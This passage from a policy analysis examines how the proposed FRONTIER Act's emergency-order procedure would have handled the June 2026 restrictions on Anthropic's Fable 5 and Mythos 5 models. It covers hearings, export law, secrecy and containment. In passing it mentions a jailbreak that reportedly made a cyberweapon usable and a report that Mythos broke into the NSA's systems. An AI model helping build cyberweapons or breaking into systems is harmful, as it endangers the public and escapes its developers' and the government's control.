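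Britain's AI Security Institute tests models only with their developers' cooperation, but ministers could make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act to prohibit specified activities if an AI system threatened the supply of money or a communications network. The Act limits prison sentences for breaking the regulations to three months, which might not deter a large company. Ministers would also find it much easier to stop people using a model in Britain than to stop a company training it in California.

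### The June order under the July bill

If the July version of the FRONTIER Act had been law on 12 June, Lutnick would first have had to decide that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The act requires a "foreseeable and material" risk that a single incident will kill or seriously hurt more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, the same threshold as in California's law. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving help with a cyberweapon that is not publicly available. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". A risk can be present long before any attack is close, so this requirement is weaker than it sounds.

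The administration's argument that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable fits the definition fairly well. The damage threshold is not especially high for a cyberattack. The White House estimated that NotPetya, a Russian attack in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage.

Anthropic's main defence was that weaker AI models could find the same flaws. Under the bill, its lawyers could argue that help from a rival's model is "publicly available". But the government could reply that rival models don't count, because the bill's exception for public information applies only if people can get the information from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Arguing that the flaws were already known would have been a stronger defence, if descriptions of them had been published elsewhere.

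Lutnick could probably have justified a provisional order, particularly if Mythos had broken into the NSA's systems as reported. A final order would have been much harder to justify, because he would have had to write down the facts and defend them at a hearing and possibly in court, where Anthropic could have presented its comparison with other models.

The table compares what happened with what the bill would have required.

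| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the July bill would have required |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Lutnick restricted the models "until further notice" without mentioning the jailbreak | An order stating its basis, the conditions for lifting it and any fix that could remove the danger |
| 15 June | Legislators knew little more than the public | The order and its basis sent to four committees by this date |
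| 22 June | Anthropic was negotiating with officials | Any request for a hearing by this date |
| 26 June | Lutnick restored some access to Mythos 5 | Publication of the decision to ease the order, with reasons |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdrew the controls without making clear what had changed his mind | Publication of the decision to lift the order, with reasons |
| 27 July | The controls had already ended | The provisional order's last possible day |

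The bill would have made the largest difference to the reasons given for the order. If the order had described an acceptable fix, it would have been easier to tell whether Anthropic had refused one, as Sacks claimed. But the bill sets no minimum time for making a fix, so officials might have claimed that 90 minutes was enough.

Lutnick could also have ordered Anthropic to withdraw Fable from everyone except its own staff, which would have let its foreign engineers keep working on it. Instead, he restricted foreigners' access and left the company to work out that it had to shut down the model for all users.

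Customers would have gained less from the bill. Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June, 11 days after the order. Under the bill, the court could have considered its case against a provisional order only if the company made a constitutional claim. The bill gives only the developer a right to a hearing, so a small customer might have had to wait until late July to challenge an order that was destroying its business.

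### Could Lutnick still have used export law?

Under the bill, federal officials, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only by following the bill's procedure. If an official used export law for that purpose, the order would be unenforceable and the developer could sue immediately. This clause would conflict with a rival bill, introduced the same day, that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

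But this protection depends on the reason for the restriction. Lutnick's letter cited a general danger that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models. If a court accepted that this was his real reason, and that the danger fell short of an imminent catastrophic risk, he could still have used export law. The order would then have had no expiry date, and the bill would not have required a hearing or notice to Congress.

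Anthropic could have replied that officials had spent the day discussing the jailbreak and that Sacks publicly gave it as the reason the next day. It would probably have won that argument. A more careful administration might say less in public and keep the option of using export law. Officials would also have more freedom if they claimed the danger was small, which makes little sense. Congress could avoid this by applying the clause to any restriction based on what a model can do.

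The clause would do even less about informal requests, such as the one asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The bill would let a developer challenge government action that restricted its model on these grounds, but a developer that had agreed to the request, or hoped for a favour in return, would have little reason to bring a challenge.

### Is the bill too slow or too narrow?

The Secretary could issue the order without a technical assessment or a hearing, so it would be fast enough for most emergencies. But the Secretary might learn of an emergency too late, because companies would have 72 hours to report most incidents. The Slammer worm infected most vulnerable computers within ten minutes. If an attack spread that quickly, the AI developer's own staff would have to stop it.

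The new office might also lack the staff to judge a warning. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* lists its many duties, including writing rules, licensing verifiers, reviewing every incident report from developers and advising the Secretary on emergency orders. Without expert staff, the Secretary might act too late or trust the first company to call.

Some serious dangers would not meet the bill's definition. If criminals used a model in 100 unrelated thefts of $20 million each, the damage would total $2 billion, but no single incident would reach the threshold. An order would bind the developer and people knowingly working with it, but not strangers who had already downloaded the model's weights. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face breach, one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam,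 wanted to add rules on containing models.

The bill would also do little about a secret megaproject. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal activity. The clause that blocks other routes covers attempts to restrict a model, but not attempts to take one over for the government. Officials could still offer a company chips, electricity and military protection in exchange for control over its research, without notifying the four committees.

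### Would too much still be secret?

Erin Houchin, another sponsor, argued in a statement released by Rep. Lori Trahan's office that incidents such as the Hugging Face breach "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Yet under the July bill, companies would report such incidents confidentially. Americans for Responsible Innovation also complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. An employee who knew that a quarterly summary was misleading would have to rely on whatever protection other laws offered.

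Supporters can reply that a company could announce an order against it, as Anthropic did in June, because section 8 does not forbid this. They can also argue that an order known to four committees would be hard to hide for long. Both points are persuasive when customers already use the model, but less so when the model is unreleased and its developer wants to avoid alarming investors, particularly if the Secretary puts the important facts in a classified annex.

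Congress could solve much of this problem by requiring the Secretary to announce every provisional order and its legal basis within a few days. In a case like Fable's, the announcement would reveal almost nothing to attackers, because customers would already have noticed that the model was gone. If naming an unreleased model would reveal a breakthrough to rivals, the Secretary could withhold the name for a fixed period and still announce that an order was in force.
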